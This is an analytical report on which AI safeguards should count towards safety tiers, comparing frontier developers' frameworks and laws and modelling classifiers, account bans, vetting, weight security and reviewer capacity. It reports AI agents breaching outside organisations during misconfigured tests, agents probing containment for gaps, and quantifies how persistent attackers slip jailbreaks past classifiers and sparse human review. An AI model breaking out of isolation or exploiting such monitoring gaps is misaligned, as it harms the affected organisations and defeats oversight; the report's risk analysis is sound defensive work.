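Unlike solvent vapour, an attacker looks for the weakest control, so a strong barrier on one threat path cannot compensate for a weak procedure on another. Suppose that stealing the weights would succeed once in 1,000 attempts, misusing a paid account once in 100, and bribing an employee once in ten. If attempts were spread evenly over the three paths, about 4 per cent would succeed. An attacker who knew the odds would choose bribery every time and succeed in 10 per cent of attempts, and better weight security would not lower that rate.

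Attackers can also keep trying. If a classifier misses one disguised request in 100 and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, provided the attacker can't open another account. Vetting and bans therefore make the classifier far more valuable, although neither would be much of a barrier alone. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a method that works once will often work again, and other people can copy it.

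Software safeguards can also change much faster than physical ones such as a concrete dike. A developer can alter a classifier for every customer overnight, while a new exhaust system in a factory may take months. This makes repairs quicker, but a faulty update can remove the protection just as quickly. Ziosi and colleagues warn that monitoring can become less accurate as models and their users change, so a failure rate measured on last month's model may not apply to this month's.

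A developer also cannot foresee every setting in which people will use a general-purpose model. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads with particular speed limits, which they call "downstream" safety. Work on frontier models is mostly "upstream" because it concerns abilities that are not tied to one application, such as evading human control. LOPA fits downstream safety much better because it starts from one cause and one consequence.

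An AI system may itself act against its containment, and this is the hardest difference to accommodate. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software tools, can try one route after another until it finds a gap. Dobbe argues that relying only on constraints inside a model is dangerous, and that engineers should expect the model to fail and concentrate on the fail-safes around it. That is a good reason to prefer network isolation to written instructions, but only if the isolation works.

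In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

These breaches show that isolation's probability of failure on demand includes the chance that someone set it up wrongly, and that an agent may discover the mistake before the staff do. They do not show that an instruction would work just as well. The number of demands also matters, as it did for the fuel plant's sampling procedure. A developer that sets up 1,000 test environments a year and leaves one in 500 open to the internet can expect two open environments a year. A checklist might catch them, but software that blocks each test until it has confirmed that the agents cannot reach anything outside would be more reliable.

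## What AI safety frameworks and laws accept as meeting a tier

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out which safeguards a model needs once it can do something dangerous. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Each company writes its own tiers and largely decides for itself whether it has met them. What counts as meeting a tier therefore depends largely on whether the framework requires a barrier, a procedure or only a result.

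### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect in July 2026. OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that September.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a tier? | A capability threshold, such as significant help with making biological weapons | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A "critical capability level" in areas such as cyberattacks or AI research |
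| Are weight security and deployment safeguards separate? | Yes, the developer must address both theft and misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Does it list measures or set an outcome? | An outcome, with examples of likely measures | An outcome, with examples | A security level for the weights and a safety argument for deployment |
| Does a written usage policy count? | Only if the developer detects and acts on violations | Only through refusals, monitoring or vetting | Only as part of the safety argument |
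| May one measure replace another? | Yes, if the argument for safety still holds | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior management, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

Unlike the NRC's fire rule, none of the three prescribes particular barriers. They are closer to the DOE's approach, except that no outside official approves the developer's argument. Earlier editions of Anthropic's policy listed required controls for each tier. Anthropic now calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

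OpenAI similarly set a standard for results. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework's second version, it promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Any mixture of barriers and procedures could in principle meet that standard.

These documents restrict substitution most by separating weight security from deployment safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, explains which capabilities trigger which safeguards. High capability in biology and chemistry requires security controls and, if OpenAI offers the model to customers, safeguards against misuse. A developer under such a rule cannot use excellent classifiers to make up for poorly guarded weights. High capability in AI self-improvement, however, triggers only the security controls.

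According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for models with High capability and during development for those with Critical capability. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and management makes the decisions.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers are creating similar risks anyway.

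### What a usage policy can contribute

The first threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic recommends that any developer argue that neither customers nor people who steal the model will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. To make this case for customers, the developer would probably need to restrict what the model does, quickly detect and act on violations of its usage policy, or do both. It would also need a strong case that people could not reliably get around these measures.

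Credit therefore goes to the detection and the response, not to the policy's text alone. Under LOPA's rules, the written policy, the monitoring software and the employee who closes the account would together count as one layer.

But the recommendation's wording allows detection to replace blocking, and whether that is safe depends on timing, as it did for the operator at the overfilling tank. Suppose monitoring software notices a dangerous conversation within an hour and staff close the account three hours later. A customer who needs six weeks of help with a weapon would lose nearly all of it, unless he could open another account, but the closure would come too late to stop someone who needs only one answer.

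For theft, Anthropic's examples are engineering measures, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates.

At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic expects developers to need a different sort of usage policy, one that covers their own employees and is backed by compartments, controls or monitoring that even the chief executive could not easily circumvent. The policy specifies what the software should enforce, much as a written limit specifies where to set a cut-out.

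Anthropic has also accepted a procedure in place of a technical test. Since October 2024 its policy has required systems open to the public to withstand intensive attack by testers. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted customers, it accepted access controls combined with monitoring. Anthropic's log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) reproduces the plan from that time, under which staff would vet a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of its work before loosening the safeguards. The plan calls this vetting a "compensating control". The arrangement has no end date, so it is closer to an equivalent measure, but the plan doesn't estimate how often vetting would approve the wrong partner.

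The current policy distinguishes between temporary and ongoing changes to safeguards. If Anthropic departs from the safeguards described in a published risk report, it must track and report the change, and it should try hard to keep ongoing changes from significantly raising the risk. The policy sets no maximum length for a temporary change, so it has the same gap as the NRC's guidance on fire watches.

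### RAND's five security levels

Frameworks often describe the security of model weights using a scale that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a developer should be able to stop from stealing the weights.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
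| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

RAND's benchmark measures for each level include both technical barriers and procedures, such as programmes against insider threats. A developer claims a level by resisting the attacker specified for it, so it can choose its own mixture of the two. This makes a security level harder to inspect than a wall rated to withstand fire for three hours. A developer can hire people to imitate an attack by a criminal syndicate, but it can't arrange a full-effort test by a foreign intelligence service.

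Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security levels in line with RAND's scale: SL2 for most misuse risks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

Anthropic includes SL4 in its recommendations to the industry at two thresholds, but does not promise to reach it alone. One threshold is for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to invent new chemical or biological weapons, and the other is for automated research. The recommendation is adjustable because developers would defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so two companies inside such a regime would not need to guard against theft by each other.

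Williams and Freund think this weakens Anthropic's commitments on future security, though not its existing protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, stressed how much effort the existing security had taken and said that standards such as SL5 are not currently possible. His argument resembles the infeasibility exception in workplace law, but OSHA can cite an employer that wrongly claims the exception, whereas a developer that finds SL4 too hard to reach on its own is held to a policy it wrote itself.

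### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision

Until 2026, Anthropic called its tiers AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined the standards for these tiers as sets of technical and operational measures, so procedures were always part of a tier. ASL-3 had one standard for security and another for deployment.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic activated both standards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

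The decision was based mostly on engineering measures. On the deployment side, classifiers screened conversations as they happened. These were the first generation of the classifiers whose test results appear above. To supplement them, Anthropic had planned access controls, slower monitoring of finished conversations and a procedure for responding to newly discovered jailbreaks.

The security side combined more than 100 controls. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which works because the weights are so large. If they filled a terabyte and the connection carried 10 megabits a second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy them, and staff would have that long to notice. Other controls mixed engineering with administrative measures. The October 2024 plan required a hardware security key, a written justification and another employee's approval before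 anyone could access the weights. The key and the software that withholds access are engineering controls, but the approval depends on a colleague's judgment.

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic logged this change as a minor revision to a footnote.

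The change shortened the list of attackers rather than replacing one control with another, so the same controls could meet the standard more easily. A chemical plant would get a similar result by deleting an accident scenario from its analysis. That is legitimate if the scenario doesn't matter, but otherwise it hides a missing layer of protection.

The policy's record of changes still includes Anthropic's reasons. The tier was meant to prevent harm involving large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to that, and that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not change the risk much. For the threshold on AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require theft.

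The reasoning is sensible, because strengthening the barrier on the less likely threat path does little while the more likely one stays open. But it compares only how often jailbreaks and thefts happen, not how long their effects last. A developer can retrain a classifier to stop a jailbreak but cannot recall stolen weights. If a jailbreak is ten times as likely as a theft and stays open for two weeks, while stolen weights remain useful for two years, theft would account for about five times as many expected weeks of unguarded access. Fewer people would have that access if the thief kept the weights private, and far more would if the thief published them.

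The timing also limits what outsiders can conclude from the activation. Anthropic published the amended text, an announcement and a report on its safeguards, so outsiders could see what had changed. But they could not tell whether the company would have met the older standard on 22 May, so they could not judge whether the narrowing made a difference.

### From required tiers to recommendations

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed what happens when a developer cannot meet a tier. Version 2.2 described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic itself promises to keep protections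 at least as strong as ASL-3.

Anthropic's main reason is that the risk depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose influence over safety. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old tiers gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

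Critics objected that Anthropic had abandoned a promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, argued that the old policy was plainly worded as unconditional. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had long let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding. They viewed the change negatively at first, then more favourably, because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment that a company will not keep. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

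Anthropic still commits to delaying development under some conditions. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its rivals with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it can too.

Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months instead of using fixed tiers. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) separates measures that block an action, including weight security and isolated test environments, from monitoring that reviews actions afterwards. An analyst would need that distinction to assign credit to these measures.

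Anthropic also reports its progress on the goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says that in October the company completed one of them, which was to find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme together. It had built an automated system and compared the system's findings with those of bounties that ran from April to September. This is useful evidence about a classifier, but Anthropic set the goal and judged the result. Williams and Freund criticise the new arrangements as a whole for the same reason.

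### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

One threshold in the new policy is met if AI systems double the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic may count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. Anthropic said on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compares successive versions of the filing, reports that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A document from the day before said, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

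Under the 2025 tiers, such a finding would have called for a higher standard of safeguards. Under version 3.4, it activates company plans for ambitious security research, complete logs of important development work, systematic checks of the models' behaviour, better internal testing of safeguards and risk reports with outside review. SL4 security remains a recommendation. The episode gives some support to the argument that companies are more willing to declare a threshold crossed when the consequences are softer. However, one declaration is weak evidence, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose risks.

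METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had examined the evidence from inside the company. It calculated from figures in the unredacted August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was contributing. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing some of the details that the company's decision depended on, including forecasts for future models.

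On 30 November Anthropic went further than its policy had planned. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company would use the time to protect the weights better and align the model more closely with human values. Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, and was moving over 100 more employees to safety work.

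The clusters are engineering controls, and making training wait for them avoids BP's mistake at Texas City. The 18,000 repairs are harder to interpret, because they show both that somebody was looking for faults and how many there had been in systems meant to protect the weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents such steps as voluntary, so the company could also end them when it chose.

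### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached its highest tier, Critical, before it had published the safeguards that tier required. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the April 2025 framework specified safeguards for High capability but not for Critical. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified them.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the early evidence about Astra and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face as its two reasons for strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training.

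OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) settled the model's classification on 1 September. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person directing each step. OpenAI released it two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. Unless OpenAI had decided on its Critical safeguards before August, it was setting the requirement when it already had a model that needed to meet it.

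OpenAI's release of Astra relied on restricting access and interrupting dangerous tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only selected users would get the strongest functions. For everyone else, safeguards would check for signs of cyber misuse or unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate work.

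The response to a flag depends on how the customer reaches the model. If a company's software calls Astra directly, the task stops, so the safeguard is an active engineering control. ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may instead prompt the user to review the flagged action, which makes a person part of the control. The user is well placed to stop an agent that has begun to do something the user never wanted. But if the user is the attacker and his approval is enough to continue, the review doesn't prevent the attack.

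The restriction on the strongest functions is likewise an administrative decision that software enforces. It keeps those functions from the general public even if the classifiers have gaps. Within the selected group, protection depends on OpenAI's vetting and on whether an outsider could take over a member's account. This arrangement is easier to justify for cybersecurity than it would be for biological weapons, since the same functions help defenders repair flaws before attackers find them.

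OpenAI published its evidence in its *Safety overview* (2026) and a longer system card, a document that describes a model's capabilities and safeguards. It said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model. According to the card, OpenAI updated some of the alignment evaluations on 22 September and, a week later, added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra (OpenAI, 2026). An agent that works continuously gives a safeguard more chances to fail than a person who asks occasional questions. With a classifier that misses one in 10,000 harmful actions, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would get a harmful action past it about every ten days if all its actions were harmful, or about every three years if one in 100 were. The tier that OpenAI assessed for the model in early September may therefore need reassessment when the product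 around the model changes.

### European and American law

The European Union comes closest to prescribing measures. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, the code's safety and security chapter has separate commitments for the security of the weights and the safety of the deployed model.

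A developer first defines its security goal by naming the attackers it must stop, who must include outsiders and insiders. The Code then lists objectives and measures for meeting them, including technical controls and procedures such as background checks. A developer that departs from a listed measure must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective, which is an equivalent measure in the strict sense, as under Australia's codes of practice. The developer need not show that the listed measure was infeasible. However, many of the objectives are broad, so two reviewers could disagree about whether an alternative achieves one.

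The Code is looser about deployment. It calls for enough suitable measures to keep the risk acceptable, and gives examples such as filtering training data, screening inputs and outputs, and granting access in stages.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The framework must say how the company secures unreleased weights and reduces catastrophic risks, but the law sets no minimum for either. A developer could legally rely mainly on a usage policy, but it would break the law if its framework promised a classifier and it did not run one. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

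New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's, which also depends on disclosure.

Developers have responded with separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that maps its practices to the California law and the EU Code, and said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has a similar compliance framework alongside its main policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the compliance framework is weaker than the main policy and contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing costly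 choices, including Anthropic's support for the California law and its aggressive filtering of biological content, but neither of these is a binding provision on internal models.

Williams and Freund had argued that if competition prevents a company from keeping strict commitments alone, it should press harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay does this. According to Mathur, it proposes that developers assess their security, monitoring and alignment before training a new frontier model or using it internally, that government agencies or licensed organisations carry out mandatory tests, and that regulators be able to block training or release. A regulator with that power would itself have to decide which safeguards to credit, rather than leave that to the developer.

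## Which AI safeguards should count towards a tier

A regulator that can block a release would need a rule for which safeguards count. It could require certain engineered barriers, accept any combination that the developer can show to be safe enough, or accept procedures only as extras and stopgaps. Older industries use all three rules, but in AI most of the detailed work supports the second.

### Three possible rules

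Under a fixed floor, nothing may replace certain engineered safeguards. The NRC's fire rule works this way, apart from its exemptions. In AI, nobody prominent seems to defend the strict form of this position. Ziosi and colleagues come closest, because they rank safeguards by how effectively each type should reduce risk. In their view, monitoring mainly detects trouble, so it reduces risk only if it triggers a timely response, and documentation does not reduce risk directly. But they do not forbid a developer to replace one safeguard with another.

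*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) supports something like a floor for AI agents, because it argues that some of the protection has to come from the system's design, including network isolation. According to the paper, filters that check an agent's actions as it works usually cannot make the agent safe if its limits are badly drawn and it has broad access to tools. The paper also cites research that favours stopping an action before it happens, since some actions cannot be undone.

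The second rule accepts any mix of safeguards if a safety case shows that the outcome is good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argued for this approach in industrial machinery. Safety standards for machines give each safety function an integrity level and list suitable measures for that level. Adler and Klaes objected that these lists do not cover machine learning. The standards also do not specify how effective each software measure must be, so nobody can tell whether a new measure for AI is as effective as an existing one for ordinary software. They proposed that the manufacturer instead argue that its chosen measures are sufficient for the particular machine.

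The third rule lets procedures count only as supplements or for a limited time. NIRS took the first half of this position on reactor fires, accepting operator actions in addition to barriers but not in place of them. The nearest equivalent in AI is a provision in an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* for models that needed ASL-3 safeguards the company could not implement.

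The third rule would exclude some permanently useful procedures if it applied to every procedure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends know-your-customer checks, in which a developer verifies who its customers are, so that it doesn't have to restrict scientific research for everyone. The developer can later withdraw access from a customer who tries to get around the safeguards. Biologists will need the model indefinitely, so it would make little sense to set an end date for the checks.

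### Measuring what an account ban is worth

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how the second rule might work. It describes a hypothetical developer hosting a model that could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer uses refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and daily updates to close known gaps.

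The developer pays testers to get harmful requests past these safeguards and records how long it takes them. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds a time penalty to their score instead of banning them, because constant bans would slow their search for jailbreaks. A second team tries to get past the identity checks to find out how large the penalty should be, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot use.

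The next step is to convert the extra time into a reduction in risk. Suppose an attacker would send *Q* requests a day to an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E(r)* extra days. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards affect only the time an attempt takes, so that

chance of success after *r/Q* + *E(r)* days with safeguards = chance of success after *r/Q* days without them

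For example, a novice who needs 300 answers and collects ten a day would finish in 30 days without safeguards. Getting past the classifier adds 60 days. The developer also bans him 30 times, and each new account takes him three days, which adds another 90 days and brings the total to 180.

The benefit depends on how many people would persist. If 40 per cent of would-be attackers would spend at least 30 days on the attempt, 12 per cent at least 90 and 4 per cent at least 180, the classifier cuts the number who finish by a factor of 3.3, and the bans cut it by a further factor of three. The bans count towards the tier because someone has measured how much time they add.

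A safeguard may weaken after release as more people attack it. The developer therefore keeps testing and promises to correct the problem within a month, if necessary by restricting access. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the limit, so a month was fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary and describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also think the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. The argument covers only safeguards on a hosted model, so the developer would need a separate one about theft of the model.

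### Separate targets for containment, deployment and assurance

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, would give the developer less freedom to trade one kind of protection for another. They start from a risk tolerance, the level of risk that society will accept, which they think regulators should ideally set. The developer then pairs a measure of danger with a measure of control, so that when the danger reaches a stated level, the control must reach a matching one. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, needs level 3 security to keep the annual risk of economic damage on a scale of $500 million below 1 per cent.

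They want control targets of three kinds.

| Target | What it covers | Measures that may count | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Access to the model, and keeping an AI agent within its limits | Isolated storage for the weights, lists of permitted software, programmes against insider threats | A security level that outsiders have audited |
| Deployment | Misuse and accidents when people use the model | Filters, safety training, know-your-customer checks | How often people jailbreak the model |
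| Assurance | Positive evidence that a dangerous model will not cause harm | Tools that reliably detect deception, mathematical proof | How much of the model's inner workings researchers can explain |

Procedures can count towards the first two targets, since containment includes insider programmes and deployment includes customer checks. But a developer that misses a target must halt development until it has sufficient controls. The framework therefore sets a minimum result for each target without prescribing how to achieve it.

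The assurance target is the hardest to apply. Campos and colleagues acknowledged in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a method that gave high assurance for large language models, and they asked developers for credible plans to create one. A plan may justify funding research, but it does not protect anyone, so a regulator who accepted one as meeting the target would be accepting a document in place of a safeguard.

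### Four threat paths

Even with three targets, a strong safeguard can hide a weak one. Containment alone covers theft by outsiders, misuse by staff and unauthorised action by an agent, and one measure rarely stops all of these. The next table treats them as separate threat paths, alongside misuse through an account:

- Outsiders steal the weights to get help with a weapon.
- A customer seeks the same help through a paid account.
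- An employee seeks it from an internal copy that has no classifier.
- An agent attacks an outside computer during a test.

Each figure is the chance that a determined attempt gets past the safeguard, so 1 means no protection. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any company's safeguards.

| Safeguard | Theft of the weights | Misuse through an account | Misuse by staff | Unauthorised action by an agent |
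|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight security | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Classifier on the hosted model | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Vetted access for customers | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Usage policy for customers | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Second employee's approval for internal use | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Network isolation during tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| All safeguards together | 0.005 | 0.0018 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

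The last row shows the product of the figures in each column, calculated as if the safeguards fail independently. This probably makes the account column look better than it would be in practice.

A usage policy scores 1 in the table on the theft path because it cannot stop someone who steals the weights. Weight security also scores 1 on the path where a paying customer misuses the model, since the customer already has access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, likewise treats security separately from the safeguards against misuse.

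Suppose a regulator allows a 2 per cent chance of success. The average across the four paths is 1.9 per cent, so a developer that reported only the average would pass, even though an employee would succeed 5 per cent of the time. Making weight security ten times as good would lower the average to 1.8 per cent and leave the employee's chance of success unchanged. Requiring approval from a third employee, if that person's errors were independent of the second's, would cut the employee's chance of success to 0.5 per cent and the average to 0.8 per cent. In this example the most effective improvement is a procedure, because it protects the weakest path.

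Ordinary risk management sometimes permits the offsetting that an average hides. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a risk in one place if it has reduced risk at least as much elsewhere. This can be reasonable for hazards that do not adapt to safeguards, such as leaks in two unrelated factories, but it is unsafe against attackers, who can switch to the weakest path. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. For deliberate misuse it usually should, so each path needs its own risk limit.

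Filtering the training data is the only safeguard in the table that helps on more than one path, which is a practical reason to remove a hazard where possible. A thief who can retrain the model may still recover some of what the developer filtered out.

### Questions for a proposed safeguard

Chemical and nuclear regulators attach conditions to the procedures they accept, and an AI regulator could ask whether a safeguard meets similar conditions. The table applies these questions to four safeguards against misuse through an account. It includes a classifier because engineered safeguards can also fail to meet the conditions.

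| Question | Usage policy | Vetted access | Human review of flagged accounts | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a specific function? | No, it forbids misuse in general | Yes, if it names the functions that need approval | Yes, if staff must close accounts that meet stated criteria | Yes, it blocks stated kinds of exchange |
| Is there no adequate engineered option? | There usually is one | Sometimes, where defenders and attackers ask for the same things | Partly, since some cases need judgement | It is one |
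| Is it independent of the other safeguards? | No, it relies on them for enforcement | Mostly, if approved customers still face the classifier | No, if staff see only what the classifier flags | Partly, if it has a different base model |
| Does it leave enough time? | It does not respond to anything | Yes, vetting happens beforehand | Only for misuse that takes days or weeks | Yes, if it blocks the answer before delivery |
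| Can someone test it? | Not by itself | Yes, with false applications | Yes, with planted cases | Yes, with thousands of attempts |
| When should its credit expire? | It has earned none | On a renewal date for each customer | When blocking software is ready, if review is a stopgap | When the model changes or new attacks appear |

The usage policy should not count towards a tier by itself. Vetted access is the strongest candidate among administrative measures, particularly in cybersecurity, where a classifier may not be able to tell a defender's request from an attacker's. Supporting a claim that vetting approves fewer than one in 100 bad applicants would be laborious but possible. A tester would need to submit about 300 realistic false applications, and the developer would have to reject them all.

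*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that layers of safeguards can prevent harm even when one fails, but this is true only if the remaining layers are working. In the path table, a bad customer gets past both the vetting and the classifier in 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 per cent, of attempts. If approval switches the classifier off, as it might for a trusted security researcher, the figure is 20 per cent. The vetting has then replaced the classifier, and a regulator should judge it by the standard for a replacement.

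Human review often fails because there are too many cases to read. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) assumes, as a realistic baseline for agents that developers use internally, that software filters the logs and people examine only a minority of cases in depth. Customer accounts present a similar problem. If a service handles ten million conversations a day and software flags one in 2,000, staff receive 5,000 cases. At ten minutes each, one person can read 48 in an eight-hour shift, so reading them all would take 105 reviewers a day. Twenty reviewers would read about 19 per cent, and if they chose cases at random, they would miss about four in five of the dangerous ones, however good their judgement. Sorting the cases by severity would help, but the review would then rely even more on the software.

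An expiry date matters most when a safeguard breaks. Suppose a new jailbreak defeats the classifier and the developer assigns extra reviewers while retraining it. A regulator could accept this for two weeks, on condition that the developer restricts access if the classifier still does not work by then. Without that condition, the repair could take years, as some of the Thermo-Lag corrections did.

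The remaining question is whether someone other than the developer approves the safeguard. Campos and colleagues want outsiders to audit security levels and independent third parties to vet the tests and run their own. The answer depends on the law and the developer's governance, and it should be the same for all four safeguards.

### Failure rates against an adversary

Much of this reasoning depends on failure rates, and critics can object that nobody can estimate them when the threat is a person. Unlike a mechanical fault such as a stuck gauge, an attacker can study the classifier to find ways past it. A safeguard that stops 99 per cent of attempts one day may stop hardly any the next if someone publishes a jailbreak.

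The evidence supports much of this objection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and wide differences in how much developers disclose. According to Ziosi and colleagues, testers regularly miss failures before release. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that meeting their control targets would keep risk within the tolerance.

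Errors can be a problem even without an attacker. In 2022 Adler and Klaes put the error rate of machine-learning models on common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in 1,000. The strictest integrity level for machinery allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, so even the best of those models failed ten times too often. The figures are old and do not come from tests of safeguards on language models, but they show why a developer should not adopt a machinery reliability target without testing it.

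But the objection also applies to procedures. Nobody knows how often a usage policy deters a determined attacker, and its failure rate is harder to measure than a classifier's. Uncertainty is a reason to give every safeguard less credit, not a reason to replace barriers with rules. A regulator could cap the credit for any safeguard without strong evidence at a tenfold reduction in risk, as chemical safety analysts usually do for an operator's response.

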